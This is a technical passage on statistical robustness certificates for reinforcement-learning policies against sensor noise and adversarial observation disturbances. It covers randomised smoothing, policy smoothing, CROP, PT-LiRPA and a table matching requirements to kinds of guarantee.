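In the two-state example with a numerical sensor, the accurate readings are −1 in A and +1 in B, and the policy switches actions at 0. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of either reading stays on the correct side of 0 with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A disturbance of size r towards 0 lowers this probability to Φ(2 − r/0.5), which reaches 50% at r = 1, so no disturbance smaller than 1 can change the vote.

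The same reasoning works for any network. Suppose the policy chooses some action for a share p of the noisy copies. A disturbance of size r moves the centre of the noise by r. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the policy that loses most from this shift among all policies with the same p. It is one that switches actions at a flat boundary, as in the example. For every other policy, the share after the disturbance is therefore at least

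Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

If this is above one half, the action still wins the vote, so the certified radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p). The radius is measured in Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

In randomised smoothing, the designer adds the noise and knows its distribution exactly, so the certificate needs no assumption about how the sensor fails. Marzari and colleagues nevertheless group smoothing with methods that bound the probability of a violation under assumed noise. The certificate's only uncertainty is in the estimate of p. With 100 copies, Hoeffding's inequality leaves a margin of 0.122 at 95% confidence, so even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.878, which limits the radius to 1.16σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 2.25σ.

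### Policy smoothing and adversaries that adapt

A certificate for single actions is stricter than necessary when some actions do not matter, such as those in Pong while the ball is moving away. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward of an episode instead. Their agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result without a vote. A budget B limits the Euclidean length of all disturbances in the episode taken together, and the attacker can concentrate them on the steps that matter most.

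The argument for single decisions would extend to a whole episode, treated as one long observation, if the attacker had to fix every disturbance in advance. But a real attacker can watch the agent and adapt. The agent's first action may reveal whether the noise pushed the first reading up or down, and the attacker can then shift the second reading up in one case and down in the other. The distribution of noisy readings may then have two peaks instead of being a single shifted bell curve, so the argument no longer applies, because it only compares bell curves of the same shape.

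Kumar and colleagues fix the argument with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They replace the attacker's random choices with the most damaging ones, so that each disturbance depends only on what has happened so far. Then they work backwards from the end of the episode. Once the earlier steps are fixed, the remaining noise is again normally distributed, and the worst possible damage depends only on the size of the remaining disturbance, not on its direction, so they can merge the last two disturbances into one without changing the worst case. Repeating this moves the entire budget to the first step, before the attacker has seen anything to react to.

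The formula is the same as before, with B in place of r. Any outcome that has probability p under the added noise alone still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under attack. For example, if an agent wins 99% of its games with σ = 0.2, it still wins at least 91% against a budget of 0.2, 63% against 0.4 and 25% against 0.6. The proof uses no information about the network or the rules of the game.

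In tests with 10,000 episodes per task, the method gave useful certificates at 95% confidence for a single rally of Pong and for Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The certified average reward against any attacker was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under one practical attack.

The method failed on a full game of Pong. The formula allows for games in which one disturbance ruins all later rewards, but in Pong a lost rally hardly affects the next one. Kumar and colleagues do construct a one-step game where the bound is exact. The certificate also weakens as episodes get longer, because an attacker who can change each of H observations by ε has a total budget of ε√H. A budget of 0.2 covers changes of 0.02 per step over 100 steps, but only 0.002 per step over 10,000.

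### CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers separate certificates for actions and for total reward, mainly for policies that use a Q-function. Its certificate for single actions averages Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies instead of counting votes. On the Atari game Freeway, the certified radius was 1.6 for an agent trained with RADIAL and above 2.0 for agents trained with the penalty behind SA-PPO. In Pong, the radius rose as the ball approached the agent and fell sharply after the agent scored, so the certificate was weakest when the choice of action hardly mattered.

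Averaging requires a range for the Q-values, which Wu and colleagues estimate from sampled trajectories. CROP clips any Q-value outside this range before averaging, so the certificate is valid if the deployed agent clips too. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) object in *Breaking the Barrier* that the certified radius is too large if the real range is wider than the estimate, but this applies only to an agent that does not clip. The certified radius also depends heavily on the range. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the same two average Q-values give a radius of 0.007 with a range from −10 to 10, and 0.086 with a range from −3.5 to 3.5. Their own method counts votes instead of averaging Q-values, so it does not need a range.

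CROP has two methods for bounding total reward. The first treats the episode as one long observation and bounds a percentile of the score, such as the median. Wu and colleagues note that their proof does not cover an adaptive attacker. However, applying the theorem of Kumar and colleagues to the event that the score stays above a threshold gives the same percentile bound, so the certified percentiles also hold against adaptive attackers.

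The other method computes which actions a disturbance of a given size could cause in each state, follows every resulting trajectory and reports the lowest reward. On Freeway, this lower bound often equalled the reward under an actual attack, so in those cases it could not have been higher. But the method requires a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state, and its running time can grow exponentially with episode length. Searches over 200 steps took between a few hours and five days.

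The stated confidence is also a problem because each state that the attacker can affect has its own 5% chance of error. The overall confidence for N such states is 0.95^N, which is below 50% from N = 14 onwards. Wu and colleagues argue that N is usually small because attackers can disturb only a few steps, but their own definition lets the attacker disturb every step. Reaching 95% overall confidence for 1,000 states requires reducing the allowed chance of error per state to 0.00005, which takes only about 3.3 times as many samples for the same margin.

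### The return lost to added noise

In the two-state example with σ = 0.5, an agent that votes over many noisy copies chooses the right action every time and loses nothing. An agent that acts on a single noisy copy makes a mistake 2.3% of the time and loses 0.125 per step on average, even with an accurate sensor. The designer has to include this in the nominal loss. Switching off the noise after certification would recover the lost return but void the certificate.

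Voting does not help a network that performs poorly on noisy inputs. Sun and colleagues added noise to the inputs of agents that had trained without it. Across three Atari games, the normalized score of an ordinary DQN agent fell from 1 to 0.424, and that of RADIAL fell from 0.926 to 0.310. When they placed a second network, trained to remove the noise, in front of the Q-function, the ordinary DQN agent scored 0.989.

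The next table shows their results for RADIAL. The certified scores hold for disturbances of up to 0.005 per step over 2,500 steps:

| Game | Score without noise | Score with noise | Score with noise and denoiser | Certified, noise only | Certified, with denoiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | −21 | 18 |
| Freeway | 32.6 | 22.2 | 33.0 | 19 | 28 |
| RoadRunner | 39,620 | 13,420 | 39,380 | 2,100 | 14,001 |

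On Pong, the noise turned a perfect score into the worst possible one, so the certificate of −21 is worthless. The certificate of 19 on Freeway may not mean much either. Four differently trained agents all scored 22.2 there with noise, and two of them scored exactly 22.2 at every strength of one attack. They probably moved the chicken forward whatever the screen showed, and such constant policies are easy to certify.

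Sun and colleagues describe earlier smoothed agents as unusable in practice and write that earlier work added noise only after training. But Kumar and colleagues also added noise during training, so the low scores do not apply to their agents. On two simulated robots, adding noise after training lowered PPO's normalised score from 0.870 to 0.783, whereas training with noise raised it to 0.929, so most of the nominal loss from smoothing is avoidable.

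The certified disturbances are tiny. In an 84 × 84 pixel image, a disturbance of length 0.005 can change every pixel by about 0.00006, roughly a 65th of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Yet the RADIAL agent with a denoiser still scored 20.8 on Pong when an attack changed pixels by up to 0.05, more than 800 times as much.

Part of this gap may come from weak attacks. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether their smoothed agents withstood attack because the certificate was too conservative or because the attack was weak. Sun and colleagues later designed an attack that accounts for the added noise. On Freeway, it cut the score of one of their agents from 34 to 6.6, while the ordinary attack of the same strength cut it only to 32.

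### Sampling inside a verifier

Sampling can also speed up a solver's bound calculations. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) introduces such a method, PT-LiRPA, which estimates the range of each unit's input from samples and uses these narrower ranges to compute linear bounds on the output.

In the solver example with readings between 0.4 and 0.8, interval bounds placed the safe action's lead between −0.1 and 0.6, although it actually lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose this lead is the input of a ReLU unit in a deeper network. The interval bounds don't determine whether the unit is active, so the verifier may have to split the problem. If all the samples lie between 0.2 and 0.3, the verifier can treat the unit as active and continue with an exact linear formula.

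The earlier arithmetic gives a sample size of 4,742. With that many random readings, there is 95% confidence that the range between the lowest and highest observed values contains at least 99.9% of all values. The remaining 0.1% could lie far outside this range, so the paper also bounds how far off the sampled range can be.

PT-LiRPA produced tighter bounds than related probabilistic methods and resolved some difficult cases that exact verifiers could not, with very little loss of confidence. It does not require a particular noise model. But each certificate covers only a single decision, and the method's samples can miss a narrow set of bad readings, just as random test runs can.

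### Choosing a guarantee

The main argument for statistical certificates is that they scale. Wu and colleagues evaluated 10,000 noisy copies in 2 to 9 seconds per decision, and the calculation treats the network as a black box. Policy smoothing certifies the total reward of agents that play from images, for which a model checker would have to enumerate enormously many states. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues recommend relaxation-based and probabilistic methods for policies with many inputs and for checks that an engineer must repeat in many states.

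The main argument against statistical certificates is that they can miss rare disasters. Suppose a normal run has a return of 100 and a disaster has a return of −1,000,000. After 2,995 runs without a disaster, the observed average is exactly 100, with no variation to suggest a risk. But the probability of a disaster may still be 0.001, so the policy's true average return could be as low as −900. Showing that the true average is positive would take about 30,000 runs without a disaster. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons as an open problem for exact methods too, because exact methods tend to overestimate such risks.

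The suitable guarantee depends on how the requirement treats disturbances and failures:

| Requirement | Suitable evidence | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most one delivery in 1,000 fails in normal operation | 2,995 clean runs | Operation matches the test |
| The return stays above a limit for 99.9% of payloads | Newly sampled environments | Future payloads resemble the sample |
| A small sensor error does not change this action | Randomised smoothing, or an exact solver for a small network | The error stays within the radius |
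| An attacker cannot push the win rate below 90% | Policy smoothing | The total disturbance stays within the budget |
| A large network rarely chooses an unsafe action in a given region | PT-LiRPA | Violations are not concentrated where an attacker can reach them |
| The robot never hits a person | Closed-loop proof or shield | The model of the environment is correct |

A single policy may need several of these. For example, the owner of a delivery robot can use sampled runs to check punctuality and a shield to prevent collisions. The sampled runs should include the shield, because it also changes how long deliveries take.
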